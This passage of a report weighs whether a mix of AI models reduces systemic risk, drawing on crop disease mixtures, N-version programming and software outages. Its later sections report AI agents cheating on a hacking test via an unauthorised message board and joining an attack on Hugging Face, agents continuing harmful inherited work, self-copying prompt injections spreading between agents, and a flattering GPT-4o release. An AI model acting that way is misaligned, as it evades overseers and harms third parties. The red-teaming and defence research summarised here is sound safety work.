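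Canadian canola went through this cycle with clubroot, a soil-borne disease that deforms the plant's roots. Seed companies released the first resistant variety in 2009, and within four years of the resistance gene's introduction, researchers found clubroot that could overcome it. *Optimizing Clubroot Management and the Role of Canola Cultivar Mixtures* (Botero-Ramirez, Kirk and Strelkov, 2024) counts 73 resistant varieties among the 95 registered in Canada. Most of the varieties on sale seem to carry the same resistance gene, from a European variety called Mendel. As with the corn hybrids of 1970, farmers could switch varieties without changing the genetics that made their crop vulnerable to disease. Clubroot has since overcome some newer sources of resistance in certain fields.

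### Can one race defeat a whole mixture?

A mixture may slow this cycle, but it could also favour a "super-race" that can attack every variety in it. In the earlier four-variety example, such a race spread faster than the others when each ability reduced its fitness by 10% or not at all, but not when the reduction was 30%. Clin and colleagues prove that, in their model, only races with the most successful number of abilities survive in the long run.

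Xu simulated a fungus in orchards with two varieties, where each winter killed most of the fungus. When the ability to infect a variety reduced the fungus's fitness by 10%, nearly every simulation ended with a single strain that could infect only one variety. Without this penalty, most ended with a strain that could infect both. Xu cites measured penalties of about 20% for two such abilities in wheat stripe rust and 15% for one in potato blight, but they vary greatly between pathogens.

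Xu concluded that super-races were not a good enough reason to avoid mixtures, provided that growers changed the resistance genes at each replanting. In most simulations, one strain took more than 25 seasons to replace all the others, longer than the 15 to 20 years a commercial apple orchard lasts. But a super-race could do a lot of damage long before it eliminated every other strain.

Few field experiments last long enough to settle the question. In Wolfe's long-term barley trial, mixtures kept their yield advantage even as more versatile races spread. Clin and colleagues cite several other studies that suggest the risk is limited. They also point out that growers have used multilines, which are mixtures of nearly identical plants with different resistance genes, over large areas for decades. Colombian coffee growers, for example, plant multilines with 5 to 11 components.

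### Four ways to use two resistance genes

One alternative to sowing a mixture is pyramiding, in which breeders put several resistance genes into one variety. Farmers can also plant varieties with different resistance genes in different fields, as a mosaic, or alternate them from year to year, as a rotation.

*Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* (Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues, 2018) compared all four strategies in a model of rust diseases in cereals. Its 180,000 simulations each covered 48 years in a landscape of about 150 fields. Some fields had a susceptible variety, and two resistance genes protected the others. The chance that a spore would mutate to overcome a given gene was either one in ten million ("rare" in the table) or one in ten thousand ("frequent"). The last column covers simulations in which overcoming a gene reduced the pathogen's ability to infect susceptible plants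 by 75%.

| | Rare mutations: both genes lasted 48 years | Frequent mutations: both genes lasted 48 years | Frequent mutations, 75% cost: a super-race became established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid | Always | In 30% of simulations | In 49% |
| Mixture | Sometimes | Almost never | In 9% |
| Mosaic | Sometimes | Almost never | In 11% |
| Rotation | Sometimes | Almost never | In 41% |

Pyramids lasted longest because a spore had to overcome both genes to infect the plant. If the mutation that overcomes each gene has a one in 10,000 chance and the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 100 million.

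When mutations were frequent and reduced the pathogen's fitness, however, mixtures and mosaics were much better at preventing a super-race. This is probably because, in a mixture, races that can overcome one gene occupy many of the plants and leave fewer for a race that can overcome both. In a pyramid, only the super-race can infect the resistant plants, so it faces no competition there. When mutations were frequent and did not reduce fitness, a super-race emerged in almost every simulation, whatever the strategy.

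While the genes still worked, the protection of nearby susceptible fields depended on how many fields had resistant plants, and hardly at all on the strategy. Once the pathogen had overcome both genes, rotation controlled disease best. So a grower should prefer a pyramid against a pathogen that rarely mutates, but a mixture or a mosaic might work better against one that mutates quickly, if overcoming resistance reduces the pathogen's fitness enough.

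The model assumes that the two mutations are independent, which isn't always true. French breeders combined two genes, Rlm3 and Rlm7, to protect oilseed rape against blackleg, a fungal disease. According to *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg*, this combination favoured strains that could overcome both genes with a single mutation.

Pyramids are also hard to breed. Canola breeders must bring in most resistance genes from related species, and these crosses often produce sterile or unstable plants. One gene can hide the effects of another, so breeders may struggle to tell whether a plant has both.

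Rimbaud and colleagues knew of only one experiment that compared several of these strategies. It tested two genes that protect peppers against root-knot nematodes, tiny worms that live in the soil. *Pyramiding, alternating or mixing* reports that pyramids did best, followed by rotations, then mixtures, with using one gene at a time the worst. The pyramided plants also trapped the worms, which reduced soil infestation by up to 90%. Nematodes move slowly through soil, so the ranking may not apply to rusts, whose spores travel on the wind.

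Models also give conflicting results. *Quantitative Resistance to Plant Pathogens in Pyramiding Strategies for Durable Crop Protection* cites one in which mosaics were at least as durable as pyramids, and *Combining Selective Pressures to Enhance the Durability of Disease Resistance Genes* cites another in which mixtures and pyramids had the same effect on the pathogen's evolution. The latter review also quotes a warning about how to judge mixtures. A gene will last longer in a mixture because farmers plant less of it. If two genes would each last five years alone, farmers could get ten years by using one after the other, so a mixture of the two has to last more than ten years to be an improvement.

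### Fungicides, surveillance and replacement seed

Growers can use fungicides to protect a susceptible variety without changing the seed. In Vincent and colleagues' model, a sprayed field produced 98.0% of a healthy crop's yield, about seven percentage points more than an unsprayed mixture. The full package of non-chemical measures produced 97.2% at medium effectiveness. But fungicides can pollute the environment, and heavy use encourages resistant strains.

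Fungicides are of little use against clubroot in canola. Seed treatments that worked in greenhouses were not broadly effective in Canadian fields, and Botero-Ramirez and colleagues think regulators are unlikely to approve treating the soil on the scale required. Farmers who give up canola for two years and grow something else can reduce the number of spores by up to 90%, but some spores survive for up to 17 years. Farmers can keep clubroot out of clean fields by washing and disinfecting machinery, but this takes a lot of time.

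Farmers can use disease surveillance to choose varieties that are still safe to plant. Aarhus Universitet (2025) tested wheat varieties in a greenhouse against six races of yellow rust and listed some that resisted all six and should remain protected in 2026. A Danish levy fund and the Swedish Board of Agriculture paid for the tests, so no single farmer had to pay for information that helps everyone.

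Such tests cannot cover a race that nobody has found yet. In April 2025, Hovmøller, Rodriguez-Algaba and colleagues (2025) infected trial plots with three races of yellow rust. In May and June, during the trial, a new race that could overcome a resistance gene called Yr15 appeared in Denmark for the first time.

A warning is useful only if farmers can get other seed. Seed banks store old varieties and wild relatives of crops, which may contain resistance genes that modern varieties lack. This preserves genes for future breeding but cannot save the current harvest. Researchers have mapped at least ten major clubroot resistance genes in *Brassica rapa*, a relative of canola, but breeders have brought only a few into canola.

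Farmers can switch much faster if a resistant variety is already in production. American seed companies still had corn with normal cytoplasm in 1970, but they needed two years to grow enough seed for everyone. Keeping a reserve large enough to replace a major variety within one season would mean growing and storing seed that farmers might never need.

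## What happened when engineers tried diversity in software?

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming in the 1970s. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, a majority would fail on only about three inputs in a million.

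### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar readings, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

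Each version was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, about 126 such inputs would be expected. Three or more versions failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one would be expected.

The students could not have copied these mistakes from their classmates, since all the common faults in the first analysis turned up at both universities. Some came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

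Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that three-version systems failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. Reliability also varied a lot between systems, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

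### Was the experiment fair?

Avizienis and several of his former students at UCLA criticized the experiment for years. They objected that the students had followed a casual process in writing the programs, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They also said that their own experiments had used a more rigorous process and given different results.

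Knight and Leveson had a good answer to that last claim. The UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not published a test of how often versions failed together, and two programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later ran such a test on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. It also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

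The size of the program was a weak objection, because the students' versions averaged 554 lines and UCLA's Pascal version had 1,288, both tiny by industrial standards. UCLA's specification was ten times as long, but largely because it prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. It also required the versions to produce matching intermediate results so that the system could compare them. Engineers who want to check versions against each other more closely may therefore have to make them more alike.

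Knight and Leveson had less evidence about professional programmers. One participant with more than ten years' experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none, but this was a single case. They argued that N-version programming could be much less reliable than calculations assuming independence predicted, but they never claimed it was useless.

### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

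A year before the experiment appeared in full, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had worked out why independence was unlikely. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both programs fail on a random input is

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which hardly ever happens.

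For example, suppose 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the other 1% causes a tenth of programs to fail. The average program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million, but here both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 100 in a million. This is true even if the teams that write the programs are completely isolated from each other.

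Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, replied that the teams need not find the same inputs difficult. If an engineer makes them use different methods, A and B, the chance of a joint failure becomes

(mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. In the example, if each method had trouble with a different 1% of inputs, the two programs would never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. But nobody knows in advance which methods will differ in this way. For systems that take the majority vote of three versions, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing methods without relying on conditions engineers cannot check.

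Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether diverse software is worth the trouble. Airbus used it in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted contact between software and system engineers, and that contact helps to catch errors in the requirements. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure caused by software design in systems with diverse versions, but they did not think this showed how much the diversity had contributed.

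Some engineers use a second version of a program only to detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if they disagree. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red if the two programs disagree. Such a pair misses an error only when both programs make it, but the system needs a safe way to respond when they disagree, such as stopping a train. A program flying an aircraft doesn't have that option because it has to keep running.

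### AI models as the programmers

Coding agents have made extra versions easy to produce, so researchers have returned to the old experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original interceptor specification to agents from five systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. The table compares these programs with the students' programs. The figures that exclude the worst program come from breaking down the published totals.

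| Failures per million inputs | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 of 27 | 27 of 48 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average for one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average without the worst program | 358 | 173 |
| Average for a vote of three | About 40 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs and had fewer joint failures, but voting helped them less, probably because a joint failure counts once whether it involves two programs or twenty. Among the agents' programs, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in most of those pairs the two programs came from different agent systems. Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than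 the smallest circle that contains them.

In Ron and colleagues' experiment on N-version programming with agents, one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, so discarding it would have achieved most of the improvement that came from voting. Their claim that the result is the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful therefore seems overstated.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues ran a much broader test. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They dropped solutions that failed three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest. A system counted as correct on a problem only if it passed every test.

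Voting among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. That was 44% of the gain expected from independent solutions, which implies that those would have reached roughly 0.95. When all five solutions came from one model, voting gave only 24% of the possible gain. The share was 37% when they all used a single language and 42% when they all came from a single style of prompt, so varying the prompt style made almost no difference. A deployer that asks one model the same question in several ways and takes the majority answer therefore gets little protection.

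Choosing the models carefully helped. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, captured 69% of the possible gain with five versions. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. The strongest pair, which included it, scored 0.97. Somebody who already knows which model is best for a task would do better to use it alone.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. Most of the 34 programs that failed on one problem had the same underlying fault, though they looked diverse because they failed in 16 different patterns. These programs used totals, such as the size of a grid, where the answer depended on how the values were arranged.

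These results are limited because the test excluded the largest frontier models and problems that most models found very easy or very hard. The benchmark for independence also treats the tests within a problem as equally difficult, so some of the missing gain is what Eckhardt and Lee would expect from any group of programmers, human or AI.

### When one model writes, defends and tests

Companies now use models to write code, review it and attack it to find flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that if one family of models does all three jobs, it will tend to overlook the same flaws it tends to write. The mathematics is Littlewood and Miller's, with a writer and a checker instead of two writers.

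Suppose a model puts a serious flaw in 5% of its programs, and a checking model misses 20% of flaws planted by someone else. If the checker's misses were independent of the first model's errors, 1% of programs would go out with an undetected flaw. If the checker misses 60% of the first model's own flaws, 3% of programs would. Ghanem proposes measuring the ratio of the two miss rates, which is 3 here and would be 1 under independence.

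No one has yet measured this across all three jobs, and Ghanem calls the claim a hypothesis. The best-known success of automated testing came in the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military research agency, where AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 flaws. The organisers had planted those flaws, so the result doesn't show how well a model finds flaws of its own making.

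Using a different model is only one possible remedy. Conventional tools that scan code for known errors, or feed a program random inputs until it crashes, are not trained on the same text as the models, so they should not share the models' blind spots. Formal proofs have the same advantage. But all of these methods check a program against some stated property, so they will pass a program that correctly implements a mistaken specification.

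### Microsoft and the worms

The experiments above put several versions inside one system. In *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), Clifford Stoll argued for variety across all the computers in a society. He was writing after a worm, or self-spreading program, had disabled part of the early internet. The worm could attack only certain kinds of Unix, and Stoll estimated that it reached a couple of thousand of 50,000 machines.

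By 2003 Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Bace and colleagues, 2003) argued that this dominance was a security risk, because an attack that worked on one machine would work on nearly all of them. It added that Microsoft tied its products closely together to keep customers, which made the software more complex and so more likely to contain flaws. It suggested that no operating system should run more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. A trade group that included Microsoft's competitors published the paper, though the argument does not depend on that.

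Computer worms, like crop diseases, spread more slowly when fewer neighbours are susceptible, but the slowing helps much less with computers. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software, doubled in number about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. With half as many targets it would have doubled every 17 seconds, still far too fast for anyone to respond. Software diversity would have helped by making the other half of the machines immune to Slammer.

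Critics replied that diversity is expensive because a company with two operating systems has to buy, test and patch both. Its staff have to be expert in both, and may end up securing neither very well. A popular system also has more people looking for its flaws.

They also objected that a second system gives attackers a second way in. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of containing a serious unpatched flaw in a given year, independently of the other. An attacker who wants to steal data reachable from either system needs only one flaw, and adding the second system raises the chance that one exists from 10% to 19%. An attacker who wants to shut down the whole company needs a flaw in both systems, and the chance of that is 1%, compared with 10% when the company runs a single system. So Geer and colleagues were right about mass disruption and their critics about theft. Much of the conflict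 disappears if each company uses one system but different companies choose different ones, though a company has little reason to pick the less popular system for the sake of everyone else.

### Updates that break things and updates that fix them

On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st piece of data when it had been given only 20. Because the software runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had disabled about 8.5 million computers by then. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

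The faulty CrowdStrike file crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, fewer than 1% of the total, so market share was a poor guide to the damage. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected. Customers who had chosen to stay a version behind were not protected, because that setting applied to new releases of the program and not to the data files it received several times a day. Sending the file to 1% of the computers first would have been a cheaper safeguard than a second security product, since CrowdStrike could have stopped after about 85,000 crashes. It has since adopted staged releases.

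Staging is less attractive when attackers already know about a flaw. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no known mass exploitation.

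PHP is far more widespread than CrowdStrike's software, and the flaws could have done enormous damage, but its uniformity also meant that one repair would work for everybody. Releasing that repair quickly was the main defence, whereas the CrowdStrike update caused harm because a uniform change went out so fast. A supplier has to judge each time whether a bad patch or a late one is the greater danger. AI makes this harder by finding flaws faster than people can test the fixes.

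That pressure may already be causing outages. In November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed for nearly a day, and a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks and blamed patching on a much larger scale than before. The details only weakly support his explanation. The FAA had a problem with a router. Microsoft blamed two bugs, one three months old and the other introduced the day before the outage. The newer bug would fit a hasty patch, but Microsoft's explanation did not mention one.

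### One protocol, several programs

Ethereum, a public network that records payments and runs programs, has tried to get the benefits of a common standard without common code. Everyone follows one protocol, but separate teams have written roughly ten programs, called clients, that implement it. Validators deposit Ethereum's currency for the right to vote on blocks of transactions. A block becomes final, and practically irreversible, once validators with two thirds of the deposits have voted for it.

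Under these rules, the damage a bug can do depends on the affected client's share of the deposits. If a client with less than a third stops working, the others can still finalise blocks. If it has more than a third, they can't finalise blocks until it recovers. If a client with more than two thirds accepts an invalid block, its validators can make the error final on their own.

On 4 December 2025, a client called Prysm failed shortly after a network upgrade. Votes from computers that had fallen behind made it rebuild old records repeatedly until it ran out of capacity. Voting participation fell to about 75%. The network missed 248 blocks (18.5% of the total) over about four and a half hours, but it never lost finality. The same bug would have stopped finality for everyone in early 2022, when about two thirds of validators used Prysm.

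Other incidents went less well when more than one client failed.

| Date | What failed | Share affected | Did blocks still become final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Prysm and Teku | More than a third | No, for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour the next day |
| January 2024 | Nethermind | About 8% | Yes |
| February 2025, test network | Geth, Nethermind and Besu | A majority | No, for about two weeks |
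| December 2025 | Prysm | About a quarter | Yes |

In May 2023, a flood of outdated votes overloaded two clients whose teams had written their code separately. A third, Lighthouse, handled the same votes without trouble. Eckhardt and Lee had described this kind of failure, in which the same input is hard for several programs at once. The network kept producing blocks throughout, so users could still make payments, but with less certainty that the payments would stand.

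The failure on the test network had a simpler cause. The developers of three clients had all entered the wrong address for one contract in the network's settings, so most validators accepted a block they should have rejected. Validators running two less popular clients, which had the right address, were outvoted.

Independent clients protect Ethereum only from mistakes in the clients. They would not have helped with a flaw in the shared design, like the one in MCP. They also cost money, since several teams have to build and test every upgrade. But validators using another client on 4 December 2025 could keep voting while Prysm's developers looked for the fault.

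## Would a wider mix of models or protocols reduce the risk from AI?

A wider mix would reduce some of the risks from AI and increase others. Planting a mix of crop varieties controls disease best when the disease attacks some varieties and spares others, spreads from plant to plant, and adapts to whichever variety farmers grow most. Mixing also helps more when farmers can't quickly replace a vulnerable variety. Few AI failures meet the equivalent of all four conditions.

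### How far does the comparison with crops hold?

| Threat | Does it spare some types? | Does it spread between neighbours? | Does it adapt? | How fast is replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust or mildew in a crop | Usually | Yes | Yes, by evolving | A season or more |
| Faulty model update | Yes, other companies' models | No | No | About a day for GPT-4o |
| Weak protocol design | Only other protocols | Not by itself | Attackers do | Months or longer |
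| Instructions that copy themselves between agents | Partly | Yes | Attackers do | Fast, if one provider runs the agents |

Most shared AI faults reach each deployer from a common source rather than spreading from one deployer to another. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, each product that used the newest version got the fault from OpenAI. A mix of models therefore protects only the deployers that use a different model. If half of GPT-4o's users had been using another model, the remaining half would have had exactly the same problem. Crop disease is different because it spreads between plants, so replacing half of the susceptible plants in a field also slows the epidemic among the other half.

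A provider can also fix every copy of its model at once. OpenAI needed about a day to do this, while American seed companies needed two years to replace their vulnerable corn. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls rapid patching an underappreciated benefit of AI, because hidden flaws do less damage when developers rebuild much of the software every few months. This advantage is smaller for parts that deployers install themselves. Each product built on MCP needed its own fix, and nobody can recall an open model that thousands of companies have downloaded.

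Attacks often work on some models and fail on others, but that doesn't necessarily make a mix useful. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested messages that persuade an AI agent to carry out an action and pass the message on. Messages developed against Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. If models generally differ in overall resistance like this, a deployer choosing among otherwise equally good models should use the most resistant one instead of a mix.

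Other evidence suggests that models have different weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues needed an average of more than five inputs to break all eight models in a group before distillation. If the models had differed only in overall resistance, an input that broke the most resistant one would have broken them all.

Attackers adapt, unlike accidental faults. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI wrote that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Widely used AI systems may be more likely to be attacked, as widely planted resistance genes in oats were. A fungus race that can infect several varieties may reproduce less well, but an attacker may face less of a tradeoff, because they can prepare a separate attack for each model and use them all.

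AI models can also become more alike without sharing a base model, unlike wheat varieties, which keep their own resistance genes when planted side by side. More accurate models already have more errors in common, so a mix that protects deployers today may protect them less in a few years as models improve, even if no deployer switches models.

### When harmful plans spread between agents

The model of spread in mixed crops is more useful when one agent can pass a harmful plan to another. This happened in July 2026 among OpenAI agents working on a test of hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. More than 50 had posted within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 joined an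 attack on Hugging Face.

One internal OpenAI model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. Sol may have been harder to recruit, or fewer agents may have been running on it. The incident therefore doesn't show whether a more varied population would have resisted recruitment.

Agents that rarely start harmful work may still continue it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four model services on 20 tasks each. On ordinary versions of the tasks, the agents took a prohibited action 0% to 5% of the time. When they inherited harmful work that another agent had apparently begun, they did so 40% to 95% of the time. Those rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked them directly for the same harmful action. Each service attempted each version only once, and the researchers wrote the inherited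 work with a specially modified model. The experiment measures how agents respond to exposure, and provides little evidence about how often outbreaks would start.

Wu and colleagues describe an outbreak with the same arithmetic that plant pathologists use:

R = d × q

Here d is the number of agents that receive the plan from one infected agent before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the chance that each recipient adopts it. An outbreak can keep growing if R is above 1. For a mixed population, they use a table of how many new infections an agent of each model family would cause in every other family. R is then the table's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which infections eventually multiply in each generation. They have not yet measured these numbers in a real system.

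*AgentWorm* (2026) assumes that each infected agent contacts five others. The most compliant model it tested adopted the instructions 84% of the time, which gives an R of 4.2, and the most resistant did so 40% of the time, which gives an R of 2.0. If half of the agents used each model and contacts were random, R would be 5 × (0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.40), or 3.1. The mix is better than using only the compliant model but worse than using only the resistant one.

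The result is different if each attack works on only one model family. Four equally common families would reduce an R of 4.2 to 1.05. Five would reduce it to 0.84, which is below 1, so the outbreak would die out. But agents at one company probably use the same model and exchange most of their messages with each other. If 90% of contacts stay within the company and the rest reach the four families at random, R is still about 3.9, so the attack would keep spreading among agents that share the vulnerable model.

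Warning agents may be much cheaper than adding a second model. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions, the agents became almost completely immune, even to messages designed to get past the warning. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the harmful instructions. *Cowpox* (2025) simulated a related defence, in which a cure spreads among agents and the immune agents form a barrier. The defence protected agents in populations of 128 to 512, though the protected share seemed to fall as the population grew.

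Harmful instructions can also spread through documents between assistants that never communicate directly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that, in larger simulated groups using GPT-5.6 Luna, such instructions reached 60% to 80% of the assistants and survived up to eight handovers. The main version of the attack needed an outside server, so strict limits on outgoing connections would have stopped it. Håkon Måløy found a similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot for Word, which could copy hidden instructions from one document into the next (Willison, 2026). A mix of assistants might stop the spread if the next assistant didn't have the same weakness.

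These are still mostly laboratory results. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI found self-copying instructions in its own tests but saw no effect outside the simulation. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for successful cases on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found attempts but no good evidence that they had spread widely.

### Splitting 100 deployers between two models

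For faults that don't spread, the earlier example of 100 deployers is a better guide. If they all depend on one model that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, there is a 1% chance that they all fail that year. Suppose 50 of them switch to a second model with the same risk, and the two models fail independently. The chance that both models fail, and so all 100 deployers do, drops to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. The chance that at least one model fails, and so at least half of the deployers do, rises to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

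| Equal groups, each with its own model | Expected failures a year | Chance that all 100 fail | Chance that at least 50 fail | Chance that any fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 1 | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| Four | 1 | 0.000001% | 0.06% | 3.94% |

Adding a second model makes total failure a hundred times rarer but makes a failure of at least half the deployers almost twice as common. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm losing half the deployers would do. With four models, losing half or more also becomes rare, but at least one group of deployers fails in about one year in 25.

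Real models don't fail independently. If each model fails with probability p and their failures have correlation r, the chance that both fail in the same year is

p² + r·p(1 − p)

The next table applies this to the two-model split. The last column uses the earlier assumption that damage equals the square of the number of failures.

| Correlation between the two models | Chance that all 100 fail | Chance that at least 50 fail | Expected damage a year |
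|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.99% | 50.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 1.98% | 51 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.89% | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 1.50% | 75 |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 100 |

Compared with independent failures, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the chance of total failure, and a correlation of 0.1 makes it 11 times as likely. Zinner's newer test found a correlation of 0.068 between model families after adjusting for difficulty. That figure comes from benchmark questions and may not apply to yearly failures, but if it did, the chance of total failure would be about 0.08%. The 0.01% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore unreliable. A correlation of 0.1 raises expected damage by only about a tenth, though.

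*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes a similar calculation in dollars, estimating how much capital a firm would need to cover its agents' recoverable losses in 99% of cases. A firm with one agent would need $2,245. A firm with 256 agents would need $153 per agent if they fail independently and $782 per agent if they share a base model. Sharing a base model therefore makes the fleet about five times as expensive to cover, but the capital per agent is still 65% lower than for a single agent, because some failures affect only one agent.

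### When is one working system enough?

Diversity reduces risk when a service keeps running as long as one of its systems works, but it can increase risk when a single breach is enough to cause the harm, because every added model gives an attacker another way in. A company that can use any one of three different models to answer customers' questions is much less likely to lose that service than if it had only one. If all three can read its customers' medical records, though, those records are more exposed to theft than they would be with one model.

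Shared weaknesses make extra models less useful as backups, but also less dangerous as ways in for an attacker. In the earlier example, two operating systems each had a 10% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws occurred independently, there was a 1% chance that both systems had one and a 19% chance that at least one did. If the two systems always had the same flaws, both of those chances would be 10%.

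Whether adding a second model makes an attack easier or harder depends on what each model may do alone. If either model can approve a payment, an attacker has to fool only one of them. If both must approve it, the attacker has to fool both. Requiring both approvals also means that payments stop whenever either model is down. At the uptimes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported, a service that needed both ChatGPT and Claude would be unavailable for about 84 hours a year, compared with 32 for ChatGPT alone. A deployer that wants only a backup can avoid some of the added exposure to attack by giving the second model access only after the first fails.

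### Several models within one deployment

Keeping a second company's model as a backup is usually worth the cost for important services. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most application developers already do this. A backup protects a deployer from outages, withdrawn models and legal bans if the deployer has tested it and the two services don't run on the same hardware. It doesn't help with a wrong answer that nobody notices, because the deployer won't know to switch.

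Deployers can also run several models together to catch such errors, but the results are less encouraging. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied agents that worked together on coding, hiring and scientific peer review. As they interacted, the agents tended to adopt the majority view, move towards extremes and become harder to sway. In coding, this hid and amplified errors that the agents shared. In hiring, the influence of biased agents lasted long after the researchers removed them. Mixing models did not reduce these risks.

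*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) nevertheless recommends different models and prompts for agents that decide by consensus. It also recommends hiding each agent's first answer from the others, which may explain why the two sources disagree. Mixing models and prompts can't help much if the agents abandon their own answers as soon as they see the others'.

Voting among models did not beat the best single model in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, even when the models never saw each other's answers. A vote therefore makes sense mainly when mistakes have serious consequences and the deployer doesn't know which model is best. Using a different model to check one model's work is a reasonable addition to conventional tests.

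### Different models across deployers

A wider mix of models or protocols is the best of the four proposals for preventing a whole sector from failing at once. It helps most where customers can switch to a competitor that is still working, or where damage grows faster than the number of failures.

An individual deployer gains little from a wider mix, much as a farmer who plants several crop varieties mainly protects the neighbours. In the two-model example, each deployer still has a 1% chance of failing.

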